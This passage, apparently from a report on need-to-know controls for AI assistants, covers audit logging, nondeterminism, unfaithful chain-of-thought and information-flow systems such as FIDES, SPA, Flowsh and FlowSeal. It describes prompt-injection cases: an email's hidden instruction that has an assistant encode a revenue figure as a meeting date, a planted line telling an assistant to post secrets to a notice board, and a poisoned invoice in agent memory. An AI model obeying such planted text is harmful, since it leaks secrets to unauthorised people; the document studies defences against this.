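Colleagues noticed Teixeira's behaviour four times. In mid-2022 a colleague saw him viewing intelligence. In September a colleague saw him writing a note from it and told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it contained or whether he shredded it. In October he asked detailed questions at a briefing and cited information he had no need to know. In January 2023 he was viewing intelligence again, after two orders to stop. Supervisors wrote memos about the last three incidents but did not give them to security officials, who received only a much milder account. Nobody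 monitored print jobs, so someone on the night shift could print large numbers of documents unnoticed.

The 1995 presidential order lets whoever holds classified information decide who needs to know it. The Inspector General concluded that this is no longer enough now that so much of that information is digital. On a network, often no person is there to ask what a request is for.

A complete log would have shown which pages Teixeira opened. But if an auditor had checked those reads only against his clearance, they would probably have looked proper. The auditor would also have needed a record of Teixeira's duties, or a roster check like condition 4 in the convoy rule. Software that flagged a maintenance worker's unusual reading could also have helped, because it would not have relied on reports from his colleagues, some of whom worried that security officials might "overreact".

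### Written rules and changing facts

ABAC can include a person's duties in the rule, but this makes past decisions harder to check. Suppose U1 reads D1 on Monday and leaves the convoy team on Wednesday. On Friday the auditor applies the rule to Monday's request using Friday's roster and gets a refusal, so a correct release looks wrongful. If an administrator adds someone to the roster after an improper read, the same check makes that read look proper.

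The system therefore has to record the attribute values it used at the time. *Always-On Agents* (2026) also points out that, without such records for an AI agent's stored memory, an auditor can inspect only the current values. A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the policy version and a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the context. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a saved copy of the context is genuine, but can't reconstruct the context from it if nobody saved a copy.

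A log that records only "permit" or "deny" is not enough to check why access was given or refused. *Brain API* (2026), which proposes a control system for AI agents, lists six questions an auditor might ask, including whether the decision can be reproduced from the record. An auditor could answer two of them from an ordinary log and all six from the system's own fuller record. The developers chose the questions, so the perfect score isn't surprising, but an auditor would plausibly want answers to the four that need the fuller record.

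Attributes also interact, so a rule with 20 yes-or-no attributes has 2²⁰ combinations to check, or just over a million. Software can check them all against a requirement, such as that nobody from nation B may read a document restricted to nation A. A person reading the rule could easily miss the one combination that violates the requirement. Neither the person nor the software can tell from the rule whether the roster is up to date.

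The log should also record why requests were refused. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design that records each refusal with the requirement the request would have violated. In the convoy system, such a record would distinguish U2's refusal for D2, which nation A intended, from the refusal for D4, which somebody needs to fix.

### What an assistant's log must hold

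When U1 asks an assistant a question, the answer depends on much more than an access rule. To reconstruct it, an auditor needs:

- the time, the user and the user's attributes at that moment;
- the prompt, the earlier conversation and the template that software wrapped around them;
- the versions of the language model and the embedding model, and their settings;
- each passage the model received, with its tag and similarity score;
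- each passage the system excluded, with the reason;
- the version of the access rule, and the result it returned for each passage;
- the answer, its tag, any action the assistant took and any human approval.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes most of the items on retrieval. It adds the embedding model's version because changing the model makes earlier similarity scores meaningless. The log needs to record the rule's actual results because a policy can be switched on without being enforced, as in the Copilot fault CW1226324.

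Excluded passages are the hardest item to record, because a system that filters before it searches never checks them for relevance. The agency would have to keep a copy of the index and tags from the time of the search, so that an auditor with full access could rerun it without the filter.

Even a complete record of the passages a model received may not explain its answer. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that auditors also need to know what information the model already contained. If nation A had fine-tuned its model on old intelligence reports, the model might reveal something from them that was not in any of the passages.

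Log entries themselves take little storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that an agent's run with a thousand recorded steps needs about half a megabyte, at 512 bytes per step. A million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte. The estimate leaves out some of the material that the entries refer to, which also has to be stored.

Products don't always record what they should. Redmond's *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) and Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describe gaps in Microsoft's logs, some of which Microsoft has repaired.

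### Why a repeated run can differ

With a full log, an auditor can submit U1's request again, but the assistant may give a different answer. The most familiar reason is sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, and software usually picks one partly at random. One different token early can lead an agent to run a different search and reach a different conclusion.

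Turning off the randomness doesn't fully solve this, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the model's calculations add numbers. The answer a user gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the system. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

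The researchers then made the order of addition independent of the load, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such results that exact repetition is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. An agency that runs its own model could accept the delay, but one that rents a model depends on the vendor, which may update it without notice. Different hardware can also change the answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

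The rest of the system also has to be the same. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists the retrieved text, the model's memory, the available tools and live data among the things that can vary. By the time of the audit, somebody may have revised D1 or tagged D4. An auditor therefore needs saved copies of what the assistant received, including the results of any outside searches.

If the system still varies, repeating a request once shows very little. Suppose a model that scores requests approves a borderline one 60% of the time. Two runs will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so a refusal on the second run wouldn't show that the first had malfunctioned. The auditor should run the request perhaps 100 times and report the approval rate. A rate near 60% would itself be a finding, because two people with the same need could get different results by chance.

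Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by separating the model from the final decision. In *Janus* (2026), a fixed program decides whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead, using only facts in the log. An auditor can repeat that decision exactly without rerunning the model. Repeating it shows why the program allowed the action, but not why the model proposed it.

### The reasons a model gives

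Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and an auditor could save that text. However, the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer, so the auditor may still not know why access was given or refused.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. The model had partly used something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

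Other experiments plant a hint, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model's output acknowledges using it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 models with 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. An agency should therefore log the full reasoning if the vendor provides it, because a short justification in the answer is even less reliable.

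These tests have limits. Young notes that three methods of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. A model may need to write out its steps to work through a long access policy, but may not need to when quickly judging whether somebody seems to need a document.

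An auditor can get better evidence by changing one fact and running the request again. Suppose a model approves a commander's request for D1 and gives the commander's convoy duties as the reason. The auditor changes the rank to lieutenant, leaves the duties alone and runs each version 100 times. If the approval rate falls from 90% to 40%, rank affected the decision, even though the model's stated reason didn't mention it. But the auditor has to think of testing rank, and nobody can test every fact in a request.

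People, like models, give reasons that are incomplete or invented afterwards, but an investigator can question an officer under oath and compare the answers with what colleagues remember. A model has no memory of an earlier decision except the log, so asking it later only produces a new explanation.

### The log as a secret

A log detailed enough to reconstruct every answer contains a copy of much of what the system protects. If it holds passages from D1, D2 and D3, its tag must be the join of theirs, so only someone from nation A with a top-secret clearance and access to compartment K may read all of it. The prompts are sensitive too, because a spy who read a week of questions about mines in one channel would learn where nation A expects trouble.

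This causes a particular problem for allies. Nation B may want to know why the system refused U2's requests, but the full record lists D2 among the excluded passages, so showing nation B that entry would reveal that D2 exists. Nation A can tag each entry separately and show nation B only part of the record, but then nation B's auditor can't check whether the hidden refusals were justified. The two nations could instead appoint an auditor whom both trust to read everything.

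Storing hashes instead of the text makes the log less sensitive, but the agency then has to keep the original passages, which are still sensitive, somewhere else for as long as anyone might want an audit. Companies also worry that courts can order them to produce records in a lawsuit, and Redmond jokes that complete audit data is a good thing except for the lawyer who has to hand it over.

An intruder or a guilty insider may also want to alter the log. To make changes detectable, software can compute a hash *hₙ* for each entry *eₙ* from the entry itself and the previous hash:

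*hₙ* = *H*(*eₙ*, *hₙ*₋₁)

If someone alters an old log entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do those after it. An attacker who could rewrite the whole log could recompute every hash, so the agency should keep copies of recent hashes elsewhere. Hashing doesn't reveal events the software never recorded.

### Testing more decisions than people could

Despite these difficulties, a model can be easier to examine than an office of people. In Teixeira's unit, one incident produced no written record, and the memos on the others never reached the right officials. An assistant can log every request in the same format, including those that are refused.

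Testers can also question a model in ways that no person would tolerate. Young, working alone, analysed 41,832 runs. An officer given the same request 100 times, with the rank changed in half of them, would notice. An agency that wants to know whether decisions depend on rank, nationality or time of day can therefore get a much more precise answer about a model than about its staff.

The results apply only to requests like those tested. If a model made no wrongful releases in 40,000 independent tests, its true error rate on similar requests would probably be below about 1 in 13,000. That would be impressive for ordinary requests, but a spy would look for an unusual one. A fixed rule doesn't have this gap, because software can check it for every combination of attributes. The agency also has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and it won't know to do so if the vendor updates the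 model without notice.

### Who answers for a wrongful release

After the Teixeira leak, the Air Force could identify people who had failed in their duties. It disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to a colonel, according to Defense One (2023). They were disciplined for "dereliction in the performance of duties", according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. The Inspector General found that three people had known they should report Teixeira and deliberately did not.

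Responsibility is also fairly clear when a fixed rule releases a document. If U2 gets D2 because D2's author put nation B on the release list, the author made the mistake. If the roster was out of date, the mistake was its administrator's. If the rule omitted the check on nationality, whoever approved the rule should be held responsible. A reviewer with a good log can tell which of these happened.

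When a model scores a request wrongly, there may be no one person to blame. The vendor trained the model but never saw the request, and the official who bought it may have known only its average error rate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of logging between the developers who build an agent and the organisations that deploy it. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep the records consistent. Assigning these duties does not determine who is to blame for a wrong decision.

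*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends linking technical changes in the record to the people who own the system, approve its use or waive a requirement. An agency could apply this by naming one official for each decision it delegates. Before the system goes live, that official would sign a statement of which documents the model may release and what error rates the agency accepts. The official would also need the power to switch the model off, because holding someone responsible for a system they can't stop makes little sense.

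An agency could have a person approve each of the model's decisions and take responsibility for them, but that person may not have time to check them properly. Someone who approves 400 requests in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, which is rarely enough to read the document and find out what the requester is working on. Although the agency would have someone to blame after a leak, such quick approvals would do very little to prevent one.

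The official should also be accountable for wrongful denials. An official accountable only for leaks would have a strong incentive to set the model to refuse, the same incentive the 9/11 Commission criticised. If refusals were logged, a superior could review a sample each month and ask, for example, why the escort's crew never received D1.

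## Which of these failures can fixed rules around the model prevent?

Logs and audits mostly find failures after they have happened. A fixed rule outside the model can prevent some failures because it works the same way however the model reasons and however an attacker words a request. Such rules can limit what information enters the model, which can't paraphrase a passage it never received. They can also track tags on that information through everything the assistant does afterwards.

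### Checking every recipient

The permission filter in a typical assistant checks the permissions of the person who asks, which isn't enough if the answer goes to somebody else. In *Position*, Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that a system should use content in training, retrieval or generation only if every user involved in the interaction is allowed to read it.

The main example is an email assistant. Bob emails Alice to ask which day would suit her for a meeting. The email also contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and suggest that number as the day of the month. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds a revenue of $7 million and proposes 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends the reply, and Bob now knows the figure.

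An ordinary permission check passes, because Alice may read the revenue file. Alice's review doesn't help, and a scan of the draft for financial data would find only a date. Looking for suspicious instructions is unreliable too, since Alice's manager might ask for the same figure for a good reason. The two requests differ in who will receive the answer. Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, the software checks whether Bob may read the revenue file, finds that he may not, and leaves it out, so the model has no revenue figure to encode. If Bob has copied in Charlie, the software checks Charlie as well, and in a shared document it checks everyone who can read the document.

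The one exception is when Alice reviews drafts before they go out. The software may then ask for her consent instead of excluding the file. This is weaker than exclusion, but a question about using Project X's revenue in a reply to Bob would reveal what the date concealed.

In the convoy system, the rule keeps D2 from reaching the model when U1 asks for a note to U2 about the strait. This protects the secret, but the note may describe the two channels as equally good when one is mined. U1 has to notice this and ask someone with authority what nation B can be told.

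The rule also depends on knowing the recipients before the search. If U1 asks for a summary of D1 for personal use, U1 is the only participant, so D2 may enter the model's input. A planted sentence could then make the assistant post the result on the notice board, which has many more readers. To stop that, the software has to check again when the assistant acts.

### Models trained on restricted documents

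Filtering passages can't protect a document that developers have already used to fine-tune the model. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the usual remedies are too weak for company secrets. Deleting names from the training data doesn't hide a merger plan. A scanner that looks for sensitive patterns can't detect whether an answer came from training documents the user isn't allowed to read. *Differential privacy*, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model, works poorly when hundreds of related records reveal the same plan.

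Some developers train a model to respect permissions, but Bhatt and colleagues propose a simpler rule: a user may have a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document used to fine-tune it. The difficulty is choosing documents and users so that the model is still useful. Suppose a small company has these permissions:

| Document | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
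| Style guide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sales plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Merger memo | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Payroll file | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The company needs a group of people and a group of documents such that everyone in the first may read everything in the second. Mathematicians call this a *biclique*. Bhatt and colleagues look for a large one, measured by the number of people times the number of documents. Their method takes each distinct permission list in turn, finds every document open to everyone on that list, and then adds any other user who may read all of those documents:

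| Users of the model | Documents it can learn from | People × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Handbook, style guide | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | Handbook, style guide, sales plan, price list | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Ana and Ben | The same four, and the merger memo | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Ana and Dev | Handbook, style guide, payroll file | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The method picks the second row. Dev gets no model, and the model learns nothing about the merger or the payroll. The company could build more models, but each costs money to train and maintain.

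No known algorithm finds the largest biclique quickly in every case, so the method uses a shortcut that can miss the best answer. Suppose three documents are each open to Ana, Ben and a different third person. Ana and Ben could share a model trained on all three, which would score 6. But no document's list has exactly those two people, so the method never tries that pair and finds only an option that scores 3. Bhatt and colleagues expect this to matter little in companies where a few permission lists cover most documents. Microsoft offered an initial version of the method in its Copilot Tuning product in 2025.

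The score also treats all documents as equally useful, so a thousand lunch menus would outweigh a single engineering manual. The paper suggests giving important documents or users extra weight.

Permissions change after training. If Chloe loses access to the price list, the company can immediately withdraw the model from her without retraining it. If the company restricts the sales plan to Ana, it has to withdraw the model from both Ben and Chloe or train a new one without the plan.

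The rule restricts training much more when it covers need-to-know than when it covers only clearance. Hundreds of analysts may hold SECRET clearance, but perhaps none of them needs all of the thousand SECRET reports that would make a good training set. An agency that applied the rule strictly could fine-tune models only for small teams with a common task, or on material that everyone may see. For everything else, it would have to rely on retrieval, where it can check each document separately.

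### Tracking tags through an agent's actions

*Information-flow control* extends the check to everything an assistant does with data. The software tags each item, works out new tags as the assistant combines items, and blocks any output whose tag does not permit its destination. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, FIDES.

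In FIDES, a secrecy tag can be a set of permitted readers. When data with different tags is combined, only readers in both sets may see the result, as with releasability. A second tag records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted.

When the model proposes an action, such as sending a message, software outside the model can check two conditions before carrying it out:

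1. The model made the decision using only trusted text.
2. Every recipient is a permitted reader of the data. In symbols, recipients ⊆ readers(data).

The sentence planted in D1 was an instruction to the assistant to copy other material about the strait to the notice board. The rules block that post without the software having to recognise the sentence as an attack. D1's annex came from a shipping agent, so it is tagged as untrusted. Once the model has read the annex, the whole conversation is untrusted, and the post fails the first condition. It also fails the second, because shipping agents can read the board but not D2.

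A system that did only this would be frustrating to use, because reading one outside email would prevent the assistant from taking any important action for the rest of the conversation. FIDES therefore hides some data from the model that plans the work. If a retrieved item would tighten the conversation's tag, the software stores it in a *variable* and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents.

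If a task requires reading the text, the planning model can send a question to a second model that has no tools. The second model's answer goes into another variable with the same restrictions. The planning model can also limit the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no to whether an email contains a meeting request. A single yes or no has little room for a planted instruction, so the policy may let the planning model act on it.

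That exception is riskier for secrecy. Ten yes-or-no answers were enough to locate a mine among 1,024 squares of the strait. A system that released such answers to people who lack permission would therefore have to limit how many each person could get and watch for colleagues who pooled theirs.

### What FIDES achieved in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. With no checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES. With suitable policies switched on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either.

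That count excludes some cases that the benchmark scored as successful attacks. In some of them, the policy had blocked the harmful action. In others, planted text changed the wording of an output without redirecting any action or releasing a secret. An attack that removed the mines from U1's summary would be in this second group. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a planted instruction could produce an empty summary, and that preventing this would require a stricter policy that accepts only trusted content.

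The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the basic agent completed an average of about 84% of tasks across the four settings without checks, but only 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with the checks, 8 percentage points more than the basic agent. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the advantage was 16 points. Both models are old, and better models use variables more effectively, so newer ones should reduce some of the remaining loss. Some will remain, though, because many of the banking tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file that the policy treated as untrusted.

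The test also gave FIDES unusually good tags. AgentDojo has no tags of its own, so the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real organisation doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. The test therefore shows that the checks work when the tags are right, but it doesn't measure how often they are right.

FIDES has two other limits that matter for need-to-know. By default, it checks the assistant's actions but not its replies to the user. A designer can add a check on replies, and an assistant that mainly answers questions would need one, since a secret would come out in its replies. FIDES also tracks only data that the assistant copies or derives, not what an observer could infer from the order of its actions. If the assistant reads D2 and then opens the shared roster of mine-clearing crews, somebody watching the roster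 could guess why.

### Tags that last

An assistant with a memory can bring back an old secret or an old attack. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent stores an invoice containing an attacker's bank account on Monday. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed, and the agent could follow the request exactly and still send the money to the attacker.

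SPA stores each result with its tag. The planning model sees only a description of the stored item, such as "invoice details", and the software restores the original tag when it fetches the contents. A summary inherits the tags of its sources, so summarising an untrusted email can't make the information trusted. The model must also write a complete plan before any tool runs. Software checks the whole plan, including conditional steps, and rejects it if any step would break the policy. This covers some of the indirect flows that FIDES leaves out.

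SPA also checks what it displays to the user. If an item fails the check, the software replaces it with a marker and shows the rest. The marker keeps most of the answer useful, but like other notices about withheld material, it reveals that the item exists.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with a small 2026 model, GPT-5.4 nano. With the tag checks on, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. Writing the plan in advance had already stopped all but four of the attacks, so the checks prevented only those four. The checks might be worth the lost work against a harder set of attacks. In a version of the benchmark that splits each task into two to five successive requests, the checks cut completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that this version barely tested delayed attacks like the invoice.

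Agents also work through a *shell*, a program that runs typed commands. One short command can start several other programs, open hundreds of files and contact a server, so nobody can reliably predict its effects by reading it. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tracks what the command does while it runs. It records each file the command opens and each server it contacts, and joins the tags. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them, and it checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can recall a request once a server has received it.

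Flowsh saves the tags with the files. If U1's assistant copies part of D2 into a notes file on Monday, a command that reads the notes on Tuesday inherits D2's restrictions, even in a new conversation. This prevents one of the ways a summary loses its tag. But the tracking is coarse. If a command opens D2 and then writes a lunch rota, the rota gets D2's restrictions too.

When a command would break the policy, Flowsh asks a person to approve it. Kim and colleagues ran 17 office-type tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol. Flowsh needed 1.2 approvals per completed task, while a permissive system that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe needed 6.7. Flowsh completed 88% of the runs, and the permissive system completed 96%. On a set of programming tasks, Flowsh needed 22.5 times fewer approvals. Fewer requests should make it easier for people to take each one seriously.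 Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as saying that users approve about 93% of permission requests from its coding assistant and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. However, Kim and colleagues assumed a perfect approver, so their experiment doesn't show whether real people would make better decisions.

Without anyone to approve exceptions, Flowsh completed 58.8% of the office runs. The result depended heavily on the data:

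| Data the task required | Runs completed without approvals |
|---|---|
| All trusted | 18 of 18 |
| Some untrusted, none confidential | 6 of 6 |
| Some untrusted and some confidential | 6 of 27 |

Intelligence work belongs mostly in the last row, since analysts constantly compare secret reports with material from sources they don't trust.

The policy in this test was also too permissive for need-to-know. It let a command send confidential data to an unauthorised recipient if nothing untrusted had influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user intended to share it. That assumption suits a defence against planted instructions, but an organisation worried about honest employees sharing too much would have to require an authorised recipient every time. Kim and colleagues note that Flowsh can enforce this stricter policy, but may then need more approvals and complete fewer tasks.

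### When tags grow until nothing can leave

The main objection to information-flow control is that tags only become more restrictive. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 staff and each of 20 sources is open to a random 80% of them. Only about 12 people could read a summary of all 20 (0.8²⁰ × 1,000). In practice the losses are smaller, because people who may read one report on a subject can often read the others. But adding a source can never enlarge the group, and any document that draws on the summary starts with the same restrictions.

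The effect stops useful work, as in the tests of SPA and Flowsh. Staff may then copy text into untagged files or ask an administrator to lower tags in bulk, after which the system can no longer track the data it was built to protect.

One reply is to track influence more finely. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that looks for a smaller set of sources from which the model gives a comparable answer, then generates the answer again from those sources alone. If U1 asks about depths in the strait and the model received both D1 and D2, the software might find that D1 is enough. The second answer can have D1's tag, because D2 was not in the input when the model wrote it. This is safer than asking a model which sources it used, but some risk remains because the software had access to D2 when it chose the sources, so the choice could depend on D2. The method also can't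 help if U1 asks which channel to use, because a good answer depends on the mines.

An agent can avoid some restrictions by planning better. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built the agent Prudentia on top of FIDES. Its planning model can see the tags and the policy, so it can complete the sensitive steps before it reads anything untrusted. Before opening a variable, it also has to explain why it needs to.

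With Prudentia, a person can vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, one approval of the email replaces ten separate approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks overall.

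Kolluri and colleagues let people raise a document's trust tag in this way, but they deliberately left out an equivalent for lowering secrecy tags. They argue that whether a secret may be released depends on the situation, so a person should approve the particular action. A clerk who vouches that D1's annex is genuine settles a question about the annex, but an officer who lowers D2's tag so that one sentence can go to nation B also releases the agent's report for every later use.

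Planning therefore helps most with restrictions the assistant could have avoided. If the task is to tell nation B something that appears only in D2, no order of steps will satisfy the rule, and a person or a system has to decide what may be released.

### Letting a model clear the content

A third reply is to give that decision to another model. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) places a redacting model between the search and the model that answers. An organisation writes its restrictions in ordinary language, for example that nobody should see patients' names. The redacting model removes or rephrases the sensitive parts of the retrieved passages, and the answering model receives only the result.

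The redacting model never receives the user's question, so a user can't use the question to make it reveal something. This is an advantage over putting the restrictions in the answering model's prompt. The system's privacy score was up to 58% better than that of existing approaches.

The other steps depend on learned judgement. Before anyone asks a question, the software attaches each restriction to the passages with the most similar vectors. When a question arrives, it ranks the restrictions attached to the retrieved passages and applies only the top few. A restriction that ranks too low has no effect, even if the redacting model is perfect.

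Suppose nation A wants a version of D2 for nation B, with the restriction that it must not identify the agent. The redacting model deletes the name but keeps a sentence saying that the source watched the western channel from the harbour office on Monday night. If only one person was on duty there, nation B can identify the agent. Al Masoud and colleagues say their system does not guarantee that it enforces restrictions implied by other restrictions. They also assume that only trusted people can write to the document store. That assumption fails for D1, so the planted sentence would reach the redacting model.

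*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that instead makes the judgement when the agent tries to write or share something. Ordinary software intercepts every attempt. It allows writes to trusted recipients and blocks writes to blacklisted ones. For any other recipient, if the agent has handled protected records, the software sends the relevant records and the proposed text to a separate model, which answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

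Across several benchmarks and kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. In one attack it cut the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%. It completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, close to the 75.9% completed by the best alternative. The agent can't skip the check, because the software calls the checking model regardless of the agent's reasoning.

Shim and colleagues also prove that, under FlowSeal, text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the checking model wrongly answers "SAFE". The proof establishes that the software always queries the checking model, but not that the model's answer is right, so the protection against a wrongful release is only as reliable as that model.

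Multilevel systems had the same weakness in the programs that designers exempted from the ban on writing data to a lower classification level, such as the print spooler. A checking model is also exempt, since it can release secret material to an unauthorised reader. Specialists could at least try to prove that a spooler never mixed two files. Nobody has a comparable proof that a language model will always recognise a secret, and it might pass text such as "How about 7 May?"

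The checking model is easier to test and log than the assistant because it sees only two inputs, gives one of two answers and can't use tools. But the proposed text may include words that an attacker planted, and Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model. Also, at a leak rate of 3.3%, an adversary who went after 100 protected items could expect to get about three. That rate is much too high for the names of agents, though it may be acceptable for a personal assistant's calendar.

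Using a model to clear content solves the problem of tags that have spread too widely, but it brings back the learned judgement that fixed rules were meant to replace. The model is safest as an extra check on text that the rules already allow, because its mistakes can then only withhold text. If its approval can override the rules, its mistakes can release text that the rules would have blocked.

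### Searching encrypted documents

Encryption can protect the document store from the company or department that runs the search. In encrypted retrieval systems such as SecureRAG, the search server works on documents it can't read. Some forms of encryption allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so a server can compare a question's vector with passages' vectors without decrypting either. The user can then decrypt a passage only with a key that matches their permissions.

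This would limit the damage from an intruder on the search server or a curious administrator. But it makes the search slower, and somebody has to decrypt the passages before an ordinary language model can use them. After that, like other data-centric security, it can't control what the model writes or correct a mistaken tag.

### What the rules can't see

All these controls act on recorded tags and permissions, and none of the fixed ones can detect errors in those records. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that permission lists can contain errors. If D2's author adds nation B to the release list by mistake, the filter passes D2 to U2, information-flow control allows the message, and every summary inherits the error. The rules also can't prevent failures caused by permissions that are accurate but too broad, like the one that let Brenda see the layoff plan.

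Fixed rules also cannot detect a dangerous combination that nobody has listed. Both analysts are allowed to read the fuel order, the tide table and the pilot's roster, so they are also allowed to see the three combined, and the convoy's sailing time passes every check. A checking model that could read D3 might notice the match and block the answer. But a user could then suggest each hour in turn, and the hour the model blocked would probably be the right one.

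Finally, a stricter rule excludes more reports and recovers none. If someone asks a question in a channel with 30 members, the all-recipients rule drops any document that even one member is not allowed to read. D4 has no tag, so if the software treats a missing tag as an empty set of readers, adding D4 to a summary makes the whole summary unreadable. Flowsh gives an untagged file a default tag, and one of its example settings makes such files untrusted and readable only by the user. That setting is sensible for a person's own files, but it would let U1 read D4 without nation B's consent.

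The table compares the two kinds of fixed rule with a model that clears content. The entries for fixed rules assume that the tags are correct, except where the failure is a wrong tag.

| Failure | Only content that every recipient may read enters the model | Software tracks tags and checks each output | A model clears the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer paraphrases a restricted document | Prevents it | Prevents it if the check covers replies | Makes it less likely |
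| Someone forwards a summary that has lost its tag | Prevents it only for recipients known in advance | Prevents it while the text stays in the system | Makes it less likely |
| A fine-tuned model reveals its training documents | Prevents it if the rule also covers training | Prevents it only if the model itself has a tag | Makes it less likely |
| Planted text makes the assistant send out a secret | Prevents it only for recipients known in advance | Prevents it | Makes it less likely |
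| Planted text removes a warning from a summary | No help | Prevents it only by refusing untrusted sources | Little help |
| A tag is wrong, or a permission is too broad | No help | No help, and spreads the error | May catch it |
| Harmless facts combine into a secret | No help | Helps only with combinations that someone has listed | May catch it, but a refusal can confirm the secret |
| An ally's untagged report drops out | No help, and excludes more reports | No help | No help |
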